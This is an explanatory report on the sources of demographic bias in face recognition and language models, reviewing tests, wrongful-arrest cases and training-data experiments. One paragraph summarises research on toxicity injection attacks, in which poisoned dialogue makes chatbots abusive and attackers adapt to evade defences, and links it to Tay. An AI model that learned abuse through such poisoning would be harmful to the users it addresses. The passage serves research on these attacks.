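NPL estimated this effect by reweighting its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. By its figures, white men accounted for 69% of arrests but 29% of the people wrongly returned as the best match at a threshold of 0.70. The corresponding shares were 7% and 27% for Asian men, 9% and 16% for Black men, and 1% and 9% for Black women.

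These shares would differ in the real database. NPL's gallery was one-sixth Black women, and the software would have fewer chances to mistake one for another in a gallery with fewer of them. NPL concluded that the mix of search photographs can matter more than the bias of the algorithm. A police force that searched disproportionately for Black suspects would put more innocent Black people on its lists even if its software had the same error rate for every group.

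### The same photographs with a different algorithm

The Cognitec software that NPL tested dates from 2020, and the company has since released several newer versions, as Biometric Update reports in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office chose a replacement from another company, Idemia. NPL tested it with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery, and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

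Every correct pair of faces scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale, and no wrong pair scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores therefore gave perfect results for every group. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At 7,727, for example, the software found 98% of Asian men but only 90% of Black women.

Comparing the two products at similar overall false match rates separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the threshold. When Cognitec's software returned a wrong person in 2.7% of searches overall, the rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for white ones. When Idemia's returned a wrong person in 2.0% of searches overall, the rates were 2.4% and 1.5%. Since the photographs were the same, most of the gap in Cognitec's results must come from its algorithm rather than from the volunteers' faces or the way NPL photographed them.

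The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and says that forces can start adopting it in 2027. NPL's evidence is narrower. Its photographs were mostly clear, while police often search with stills from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times the size of the test gallery, so each search has about a hundred times as many chances to turn up a lookalike. The comfortable margin between the scores of correct and incorrect matches may shrink or disappear.

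Even this unusually clean comparison doesn't show why one algorithm was fairer. Idemia may have trained on a more varied set of faces, on far more faces of every kind, or with a better method. NPL received a program it could run but no account of its training data, and NIST tests algorithms in the same way. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the British data protection regulator, the ICO, urged police to test routinely for bias and listed the design of the technology, the training data and the make-up of the watchlist as possible sources. An auditor who can only submit photographs can check the watchlist's effect by changing the gallery, but can't separate the effects of the design from those of the training data.

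### From a false match to an arrest

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home and in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police had run a face search on a poor-quality still from the security video, and the software had returned Williams's old driving licence photograph as a possible match. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft. She picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

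The software wrongly rated an innocent man as similar to the thief. Police often run such searches with no similarity threshold, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50. As Grother and colleagues note, every search for someone who isn't in the gallery then produces false candidates, whatever the person's race, and the outcome depends on the people who review the list.

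It was the police who decided to treat a candidate as a suspect. The line-up was hardly independent of the software match, because the software had picked Williams for his photograph's resemblance to the man in the video, and the contractor compared his photograph with her memory of the same video. An alibi, phone records or a witness from the shop would have been an independent check. If the detective had looked for one, the false match would probably not have harmed Williams.

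Most of the publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match involve Black people. Unequal error rates could produce this pattern, but so could police searching for Black suspects more often, or skipping checks more often when the suspect was Black. The list is also incomplete because it mainly includes people who sued or found a journalist. If a system falsely matched Black men five times as often as white men, four in five of its false matches for Black men would not have happened at the rate for white men, but nobody could tell which ones.

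British rules forbid officers to rely on a match alone. According to the Home Office's summary, a trained operator and then an investigating officer must review each result and look for other evidence. After NPL's findings, the government asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches. It also asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

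Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on coverage in *The Guardian*, describes the inspectors' November 2026 finding that practice sometimes fell short of the rules. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some checked too little before they acted. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Fairer software would not correct these failures of police conduct. But the inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so careless checking puts them at greater risk.

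## Experiments that change the text a model learns from

To find out whether text causes a bias, researchers can train copies of one model on different texts, keeping its design, the training procedure and the test questions the same. Any difference in the copies' behavior then comes from either the text or chance, because training usually involves random choices that can make even copies trained on identical text differ slightly. To account for chance, careful researchers train several copies on each text or check what happens after an arbitrary change to the text.

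### Removing a few newspaper articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, deleted selected articles from a collection and retrained an embedding on the rest. Their main collection was 20 years of *The New York Times*. They measured how strongly the embedding associated science with men and the arts with women. For each science or arts word, they subtracted its average similarity to female words from its average similarity to male words. The bias score was the average result for the science words minus the average for the arts words, divided by the standard deviation of the results for all the words. A score of zero would mean no difference between the two groups, and the embedding trained on the full collection scored 1.14.

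Brunet and colleagues estimated how much each article contributed to the score, because retraining the embedding without each article in turn would have taken too long. They then removed the articles with the largest estimated contributions and retrained the embedding to check the estimates. Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed the score, so that the embedding associated science more with women. With word2vec, a different method of building embeddings, removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the collection, cut the score from 1.35 to 0.11 without making the embedding significantly worse at solving analogies.

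Across two collections and two kinds of bias, removing randomly chosen sets of documents changed the bias score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, compared with 38 of 40 for targeted sets. Brunet and colleagues trained several embeddings for each comparison because the scores varied between runs even on the same text.

Most of the articles that strengthened the link between men and science described the work of male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. Articles that weakened the link included interviews with female doctors and scientists, and a report on the obstacles facing women in astronomy. An article about discrimination can thus reduce an embedding's bias, because it mentions women and astronomy together.

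The experiment shows that these articles caused the association, but not that the newspaper misrepresented science. If nearly all the new members of the Academy were men, the list was accurate, and deleting it makes the embedding less biased but the text a less accurate record of the world. The association could come from historical bias, selective reporting or both.

The figure of 0.07% is also partly due to a weakness in the score. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", each the rarest word in its list. A few articles can greatly change an embedding's numbers for a rare word, and the score gives that word as much weight as a common one.

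Simple word counts were poor at finding the influential documents. In a collection of Wikipedia articles in simplified English, removing the ten articles chosen by a count-based method reduced the score by 4%, while removing the ten chosen by Brunet and colleagues' method reduced it by 40%. Some of the most influential newspaper articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. Totals like those for the OLMo training data can therefore miss text that strongly affects what a model learns.

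### Bestsellers from seven decades

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, changed much more of the text at once. They collected 593 bestselling novels published between the 1950s and the 2010s and used them to fine-tune (train further) the language models Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral, making seven copies of each model, one for each decade. They then asked every copy to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each. GPT-4 sorted the answers by the sex of the person described. The researchers checked 50 of its classifications, taken from four of the study's questions, including the one about the CEO, and found 46 correct.

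The table shows the share of answers in which the chief executive was a woman or a man. In the rest, the chief executive was non-binary or their gender was unclear.

| Decade of novels | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men | Gemini: women | Gemini: men | Mixtral: women | Mixtral: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 14% | 70% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 28% | 44% | 20% | 50% |
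| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 24% | 48% | 12% | 66% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 28% | 44% | 32% | 46% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 30% | 46% | 28% | 50% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 32% | 42% | 16% | 44% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 22% | 42% | 30% | 46% |

Madhusudan and colleagues emphasise that the share of Llama 3's answers describing a woman rose from 8% to 22%. With 50 answers per decade, that is a rise from 4 answers to 11, and the counts for the decades in between were 2, 4, 2, 6 and 6. If the first and last copies were equally likely to describe a woman, a difference at least this large would still appear about 9% of the time. Pooling the decades gives somewhat stronger evidence. Women appeared in 12 of 200 answers from the copies tuned on the first four decades and in 23 of 150 from the other three, although this split was chosen after seeing the results.

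The other two models give the rise in women only partial support. Gemini went from 20% to 22%, while Mixtral went from 14% to 30% with large swings on the way. The decline in men is more consistent, at 18 to 24 percentage points in all three models, but women did not always take their place. Between the 1980s and 1990s copies of Llama 3, men fell by 26 points and women rose by 8, while answers with no clear sex rose by 16. Something similar happened when the researchers asked who cleaned the house. Women fell from 50% of Llama 3's answers in the 1950s copy to 18% in the 2010s copy, but men were at 8% in both. (One Gemini copy gave the housework to a team of robots.)

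### Did the novels cause the change?

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases came mainly from the books, not from the models' design or earlier training. Their main evidence is that the three models gave similar answers after tuning. In those answers, averaged over the seven decades, men were 47% to 53% of the chief executives and women were 69% to 73% of the nurses.

The models may have given similar answers about these jobs before they were tuned on the novels, since all three had already been trained on enormous amounts of text. The researchers published the untuned models' answers only as averages over several questions, so nobody can check this for nurses or chief executives. The models' answers also differed substantially after tuning on the same novels. On average, women were 26% of the chief executives in Gemini's answers but only 10% in Llama 3's. That 16-point gap is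 larger than the 14-point rise in Llama 3's answers from the first decade to the last.

The word "CEO" never appears in the 1950s novels. The copies tuned on them may have learned from the novels that people in charge are usually men, and applied this to a job title learned in earlier training. Or the old-fashioned prose may have triggered what they had already learned about the 1950s, including from modern writing about that decade. The novels changed the answers in both cases, but in the second the stereotype came from earlier training.

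Gemini may also have been trained on some of the same novels before the experiment. Depending on the decade, 59% to 92% of the titles appear in Books3, a collection that developers have used to train language models. Madhusudan and colleagues tuned Gemini separately on novels from inside and outside Books3 and found no significant difference. But they measured how often names from the novels appeared in Gemini's output, which is little evidence about its assumptions about jobs.

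The experiment also used only one tuned copy of each model per decade. Brunet and colleagues' scores varied between runs on identical text, and a second Llama 3 tuned on the same 1950s novels might likewise have given 2 women or 7 instead of 4. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a few dozen novels can change a model's answers about jobs, but weak evidence that changing attitudes in fiction explain the rise from 8% to 22%.

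### Models trained only on old text

A model trained without modern text cannot draw on modern ideas about the past. Several groups have recently built such models from scratch. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946, which economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library.

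A larger model, talkie-1930, was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists the sources as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The model's developers also trained a second model on modern web pages. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the second model has the same design and used the same amount of training computation. Comparing the two looks like an ideal way to measure how old text affects a model's assumptions about women and jobs.

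No such measurement has come to light for talkie, TypewriterLM or Ranke-4B. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on past events, school science questions, common-sense reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, but did not report a test of gender and occupation. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* comes closest, with an informal look at the characters talkie invents. Their professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (a typesetter), and closely matched those of the well-off, literate people who published in English in the nineteenth century. One would expect this from a model that inherits the gaps in what people published and libraries kept, but the article gives only an impression, without counting women and men.

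Talkie and its twin also differ in more than the period of their training text. *Introducing talkie* suggests that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects may partly explain why talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests. The mix of subjects could affect a gender test too. If women rarely appear in patents, for example, a model trained on many patents might associate "engineer" with men more strongly than one trained on novels from the same year. A better comparison would match the two collections by type of writing, or use versions of Ranke-4B with different cut-off dates.

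According to *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie-1930's training text covers the century from 1831 to 1930 but probably leans towards the later years, when publishers produced more books. Talkie's writing tends to sound more modern than a typical nineteenth-century passage. A gender score from talkie would therefore average over a century of changing work, with more weight on the last decades.

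Modern material can also slip into an old collection. Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly identified the American president of 1936. They traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running publication that the library had catalogued under the year it began. Even by a lenient standard, however, TypewriterLM showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of the later events they asked about. But Luo and colleagues warn that later social values are harder to detect than later facts, and modern attitudes to women's work would distort what a gender test is meant to measure.

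Teaching a historical model to hold a conversation creates a similar risk. Talkie's developers trained its conversational version on material from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used another language model to judge its answers. Luo and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback brings in modern habits of language and behaviour. They tuned their own model on answers that could use only words from old documents, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The version that only continues text would be safer for a test of gender and occupation, especially since later training changed the share of women in OLMo's answers.

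### Text that returns to the model

A chatbot that keeps learning after its release can help create its own training text, as Tay may have done. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) found that abusive dialogue in the training data could make chatbots abusive in later conversations, and that attackers could weaken several existing defences by adapting to them. The result makes the popular explanation that Tay learned abuse from its conversations technically plausible, but does not show that this happened.

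Models can also learn from text they wrote themselves. As people publish more machine-written text, developers who collect training data from the web gather more of it. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied this feedback with a small language model and 27,752 short biographies written by people, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. They first trained the model on those biographies. Then they had it write new ones, trained it on its own output, and repeated the process for five rounds.

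After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy for women from its accuracy for men. The table shows the root mean square of these differences in percentage points, a typical gap that ignores their direction and gives large ones extra weight. In one version, the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

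| Further rounds of training | Human-written text only | Own text, continuing real openings | Own text, after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | not tested | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The column for human-written text shows that repeated training on real biographies did not widen the gap. The increase in the other columns must therefore come from something about the model's own text. The researchers also ran both versions with the model reset before each round, so that only the text carried over. The gap still widened, to 17.9 and 18.9 points after five rounds.

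In the version with real openings, the gap grew for 20 of the 28 professions, shrank for seven and stayed at zero for one. At the start, the model recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and after five rounds the gap was 43 points. For attorneys, the gap in men's favour grew from 21 points to 49.

The more equal mistakes in the last column may reflect a model that was getting worse for everyone rather than recovering. By the fifth round it scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, about the same as guessing, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%.

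Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that bias increased before the model's general performance seriously declined. The first round supports this, since the gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four versions while the knowledge score fell by less than two points. Later rounds are harder to interpret because the knowledge score also dropped substantially with human-written text.

The temperature setting of 0.9 may have caused the widening, because it slightly favoured the more likely words. If a model gives one of two words a 60% chance, it will write that word about 61% of the time at that setting. If the next model learns the new proportion exactly and the cycle repeats, the share reaches about 66% after five rounds. Proskurina and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their model's growing errors may also have contributed.

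The model in this experiment has only half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and after the first stage all its training examples were at least partly machine-written. Text collected from the web is a mixture of human and machine writing, and other researchers have found that keeping enough human text can prevent or slow the general decline in quality. This experiment does not show whether keeping human text would also stop the gender gap from widening.

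## Experiments that change the mix of faces in training

### PULSE and the photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that makes sharp portraits from blurred ones, and got back a picture of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) describes similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, replied in a tweet preserved in the AI Incident Database: "You can’t just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." According to The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, 2020), LeCun answered that he had meant only this case, in which the bias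 clearly came from the data.

PULSE searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that looks like the input when shrunk (Menon, Damian and colleagues, *PULSE*, 2020). Many different faces can pass that test, so PULSE does not recover lost detail. StyleGAN had learned from a collection of Flickr portraits, and VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reports that part of the collection contained far more white women and men than Black women.

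After the dispute, Menon and colleagues revised their paper and tested several explanations for the bias. Changing the region that PULSE searched or starting from many random points seemed to make no difference. PULSE found a fitting face for 79% of the Black people and 83% of the white people in a sample from FairFace, a difference they considered too small to be the main cause. They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, and cited a study in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black. The artist Mario Klingemann instead blamed PULSE's search method. He used a different method with StyleGAN and got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama.

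Both explanations could be partly right. Suppose a dim, blurred portrait fits 20% of the Black faces that StyleGAN can generate and only 5% of the white ones. Of every 1,000 generated faces, about 20 Black faces and 36 white faces would fit. A search that picked one of these at random would return a white face 64% of the time, even though a generated Black face is four times as likely to fit the portrait. A search that tended to settle on the most common kind of face would return a white one almost every time. In this example, the mix of faces StyleGAN generates makes a white result more likely than a Black one, and the search method can make it more likely still.

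LeCun predicted that the same system, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Menon and colleagues did not test this, because they did not retrain StyleGAN on other faces. Even a test that confirmed the prediction would answer only part of the criticism. Deborah Raji told The Verge that it was negligent to release such a program without trying it on people of colour, and that criticism would apply whatever caused the error.

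### Training on one group at a time

Face recognition researchers have run the kind of experiment that the PULSE dispute lacked. In *Face Recognition Performance*, Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) compared six algorithms on 102,942 mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office. Three were commercial products, two used fixed formulas and learned nothing from faces, and one could be retrained as the researchers chose. If the fixed formulas had trouble with the same groups as the commercial products, skewed training data could hardly be the whole explanation.

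The commercial products and the fixed formulas were all less accurate for women, Black people and those aged 18 to 30. The fixed formulas still depended partly on training data, because they relied on a commercial product to find the eyes and line up each face. If that product located some groups' eyes less precisely, its errors would have affected the formulas' results.

Klare and colleagues then trained the sixth algorithm on one group at a time, which improved accuracy for racial and age groups. But training on women alone made the algorithm worse at recognising women than training on both sexes, according to a later summary in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020). Klare and colleagues also found that an evenly mixed training set gave consistently high accuracy for every group, and recommended it as an alternative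 to keeping a separate algorithm for each.

### Equal numbers of women and men

Albiero and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with modern neural networks. They drew seven training sets from each of two large face collections. Five of the seven were equal in size but had different shares of women. They trained a network on every set with each of three loss functions (formulas for scoring a network's mistakes during training), for 42 training runs in all.

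The table shows how often the most accurate combination of collection and loss function failed to match two mugshots of the same person, at a setting that allowed one false match per 100,000 comparisons.

| Women in training | White men missed | White women missed | Black men missed | Black women missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 5.06% | 0.19% | 2.12% |
| 25% | 0.79% | 3.49% | 0.22% | 1.42% |
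| 50% | 0.76% | 2.55% | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| 75% | 1.41% | 2.43% | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 100% | 9.09% | 2.29% | 5.21% | 1.65% |

The share of women clearly affected the errors. White women's rate halved as their share of the training faces rose from none to half. But with equal shares, the network still missed white women more than three times as often as white men, and Black women more than five times as often as Black men. Among these five mixes, the gap was smallest at 75% women, and the same was true on two other test sets. (The paper's abstract attributes the smallest gap to a set with more men, which contradicts its own tables.)

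Training only on men gave the best accuracy for men in 20 of the 24 combinations of collection, loss function and test set, but training only on women gave the best accuracy for women in six. In terms of the sampling theory described earlier, including men's faces in training improved accuracy for women a good deal.

Balancing a dataset by deleting people is risky. Albiero and colleagues removed about 37,000 men from the larger collection to match its 22,499 women. With the most accurate loss function, the share of white women missed rose from 0.61% to 0.91%, and men's results also got worse. With the simplest loss function, the same deletion improved accuracy for both sexes. The best mix therefore depends on how the developer trains the network, and equal numbers will not be best for every system.

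### Equal numbers from four racial groups

Mei Wang and colleagues, who introduced the race-balanced test set Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) in 2019, also built a training set called BUPT-BalancedFace. It has about 7,000 people in each of four groups, labeled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. According to *LabellessFace* (2024), Wang and colleagues showed that training on this set reduces racial bias compared with training on the usual skewed collections.

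But a substantial gap remains. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on the full balanced set and tested on RFW was 96.7% accurate for white faces and 93.4% accurate for African faces, so its error rate was twice as high for African faces. Part of that gap could come from the test, because RFW uses especially similar pairs of different people within each group, and one group's pairs may be harder than another's.

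In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues looked for a mix that would work better than equal shares. They trained networks on 89 mixes of the four groups, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person. They measured bias as the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero if all four are the same. The study's main example compares equal shares with a mix that was 30% African. Average accuracy was 74.8% with both, but the 30% African mix lowered the variance from 13.5 to 8.2 and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 9.0 percentage points to 7.6.

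The full results make this comparison less impressive. The next table gives each group's accuracy when one group at a time had 30% of the training faces and the others had 23.3% each.

| Training mix | African | Asian | White | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 13.5 |
| 30% African | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| 30% Asian | 72.1% | 71.0% | 79.7% | 74.7% | 11.2 |
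| 30% white | 71.9% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 11.4 |
| 30% Indian | 71.8% | 71.7% | 79.7% | 75.1% | 10.5 |

The evidence that equal shares are an especially bad choice is weak. Every departure from equality appeared to reduce the bias, even one that added white faces, the group that already had the highest accuracy. It is more likely that the equal mix got a high variance by chance. If accuracy for white faces had been half a point lower, which is within the variation that Gwilliam and colleagues found when they repeated other trainings, the variance would have been about 1.4 lower. The benefit of extra African faces is probably real, though, because mixes with 35% and 40% African faces also had low variances of 8.2 and 9.4.

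The networks trained on a single group are clearer evidence that accuracy on a group doesn't depend only on its share of the training data. A network trained only on Asian faces correctly judged 71.8% of Asian test pairs, while one trained only on white faces correctly judged 76.4% of the same pairs and one trained only on African faces 75.0%. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that faces often filled more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training pictures than in the test pictures. This mismatch may explain why training on those pictures helped less, even though the dataset had equal numbers of people from each group.

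### Who counts as a member of a group

Neto and colleagues argue that BUPT-BalancedFace is balanced on the wrong measure, because its labels put each person wholly into one of four groups although appearance varies continuously. They trained a classifier to estimate how strongly each picture resembled each group, and averaged the estimates for each person. Then they removed half the people from one group and retrained the recognition network to test whether it mattered which people remained.

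For African faces, the choice of which people to keep affected accuracy. Keeping the 3,500 people with the highest scores gave an accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 91.9% for 3,500 chosen at random and 90.0% for the 3,500 with the lowest scores. The choice made a difference of less than one percentage point for Indian faces and almost none for Asian and white faces. Of the four groups, only the results for African faces give good support to the claim that some people represent their group better than others.

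Neto and colleagues next built smaller training sets by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring person from whichever group had the lowest average score. Compared with removing the same number of people at random, this usually narrowed the gaps without lowering average accuracy. The most equal result came from removing half of all 28,000 people:

| Training set | African | Asian | White | Indian | Average |
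|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,000 people | 93.4% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 14,000, chosen at random | 90.0% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| 14,000, chosen by score | 91.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups fell from 3.3 points to 1.3, but accuracy was lower for every group than with the full dataset. This is hardly an improvement for the people the change was supposed to help, because the system makes more mistakes with African faces too. Removing only 1,000 people by score avoided this loss and raised accuracy for African faces to 93.8%, but so did removing 1,000 at random.

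As Neto and colleagues acknowledge, a high score shows only that the classifier can easily assign a picture to one of the dataset's categories. Removing people with low scores may remove labelling mistakes, but it also removes people of mixed or unusual appearance. (The method still narrowed the gaps after the researchers corrected suspected labelling mistakes.) RFW sorts everyone into the same four groups, so testing on it can't show whether the resulting system makes more errors on people who fit none of them well.

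### The design of the network

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, changed the network instead of the mix of faces. They did 355 training runs on gender-balanced subsets of two celebrity datasets, using 29 network designs and various training settings. To measure bias, they counted, for each picture, how many pictures of other people the system placed closer to it than the nearest other picture of the same person, and compared the average count for men with the average for women.

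The gap between men and women varied widely between designs and had little relation to accuracy. Among reasonably accurate networks, the correlation between error and gap was 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other, so the most accurate design may not be the fairest. An automated search then found new designs that were more accurate and fairer than the leading existing ones. Some existing designs gave very different results when the researchers retrained them with new random starting values, so a ranking based on one run of each would be unreliable.

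Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are inherent in the designs themselves, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. They compared designs using the same faces, so they showed that design matters for those faces. Albiero and colleagues showed that the choice of faces also matters, by changing the faces while keeping the design fixed. A design may also be unfair only with certain training data, just as removing men from the training data improved results for women under one loss function and worsened them under another.

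Dooley and colleagues also cite earlier work in which untrained networks with random settings already had similar gaps. This is evidence that the training faces are not the only cause. But the gaps could come from the test photographs as easily as from the networks' design, for example if pictures of the same woman differ more from one occasion to the next than pictures of the same man.

### The tail of similarity scores

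The experiments with racial balance measured accuracy on RFW, which has 6,000 pairs of faces for each group. An airport or a police force compares far more faces than that, so much rarer errors also matter. Within one group, most pairs of different people have low similarity scores, but the distribution has a thin tail of lookalikes with high scores. The operator sets the match threshold far out in that tail, and every pair of different people above it is a false match.

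The next table uses invented scores that follow a bell curve, with a threshold of 57. Group A is well represented in the training data, but group B is not until the developer balances the data.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Pairs above 30 | Pairs above 57 (false matches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 10 | 16% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Group B before balancing | 25 | 12 | 34% | 38 in 10,000 |
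| Group B after balancing | 20 | 12 | 20% | 10 in 10,000 |

Balancing has removed the difference in averages, but group B still has about ten times as many false matches because its scores are slightly more spread out. This small difference in spread greatly increases the number of scores at the edge of the curve, where false matches occur. It has little effect near the middle, so the groups look nearly equal when only typical pairs are compared.

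Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that balancing doesn't fully remove the gaps because of how face recognition systems are usually trained. Common training methods pull each picture towards a central point that stands for that person and push it away from other people's central points. The finished system compares two pictures directly, so this training does little specifically to separate the rare pairs of lookalikes. Linghu and colleagues added a step that finds the ten faces most similar to each face, from other people in the same group, and pushes them away from it.

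They also trained an ordinary network on two datasets, BUPT-BalancedFace and a larger, unbalanced one. Their measure of inequality is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. They tested on RFW and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW).

| Inequality in | Balanced training | Larger, unbalanced training |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, RFW | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| False matches, BFW | 0.440 | 0.820 |
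| Missed matches, RFW | 0.135 | 0.064 |
| Missed matches, BFW | 0.198 | 0.135 |

After balanced training, false matches were much more equal across groups on BFW, but not on RFW. Missed matches were more equal on both benchmarks after unbalanced training. The unbalanced set was also larger, with about two million images to the balanced set's 1.3 million, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

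The false-match figures for RFW seem to depend on very few errors. Across all the methods tested, they move in steps of about 0.06, as one would expect if each network made about 11 false matches in total. Eleven false matches divided 7, 2, 2 and 0 among the four groups give an inequality of 0.64. Moving one of them from the first group to the second gives 0.58, the figure Linghu and colleagues report for their new method after balanced training. On this reading, the improvement over the ordinary network amounts to a single false match. The method had a more substantial effect on BFW with a larger network, where inequality fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Measuring rare errors reliably takes far more pairs than RFW has, which is one advantage of government tests like NIST's that use millions of photographs.

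Linghu and colleagues also criticise the usual way of reporting results, in which researchers choose the best threshold for each group separately. In the invented example, a threshold of 64 for group B would give it the same false match rate as group A. Accuracy figures calculated this way make systems look fairer than they are in use, where one threshold usually applies to everybody.

### Photographs, hair and cosmetics

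If systems still recognise women less reliably than men after the training data is balanced, something else must contribute to the gap. Long hair and cosmetics are popular explanations. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) found that women are at a disadvantage in two ways. Two pictures of the same woman tend to get lower similarity scores than two pictures of the same man, and pictures of two different women tend to get higher scores than pictures of two different men.

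The difference persisted when the researchers then repeated the comparison using only neutral expressions, only level heads, and only foreheads free of hair and hats. It also persisted when they controlled for makeup, according to the summary by Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer. It shrank but did not disappear when they trained a network on equal numbers of women and men. None of these factors can be the whole explanation, though each may be part of it. For instance, hair also covers cheeks and ears, which a check of the forehead would miss.

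Image quality appears to matter a great deal. The most accurate network that Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained on equal numbers of men's and women's faces found 99.99% of men's matches and 99.95% of women's in sharp photographs taken under controlled conditions at a university. In pictures and videos of celebrities from the web, the same network found 52% of men's matches and 27% of women's. The two sets of images showed different people, but the result suggests that good photographs can nearly close the gap that remains when training uses equal numbers of each.

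The evidence on lighting is less direct. Klare and colleagues used mugshots with standardised lighting and a plain grey background, yet the algorithms still did worse with Black people, so varied lighting cannot have been the only cause. But darker skin reflects less of the same light, and a camera set for lighter faces can lose detail in darker ones. In NIST's later tests on mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches, so the disadvantage that Klare and colleagues found is not a fixed property of darker faces. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers would need to photograph the same people at several camera settings and test the same trained system on all the pictures.

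Errors in the training labels can matter more than any group's share of the data. One loss function worked very well with one of Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer's collections but failed almost completely with the other, finding about 0.01% of matches in the web pictures. Training on just as few people from the better collection restored much of the accuracy, so a shortage of people wasn't the cause. The researchers suspect that many pictures in the worse collection were labelled with the wrong name.

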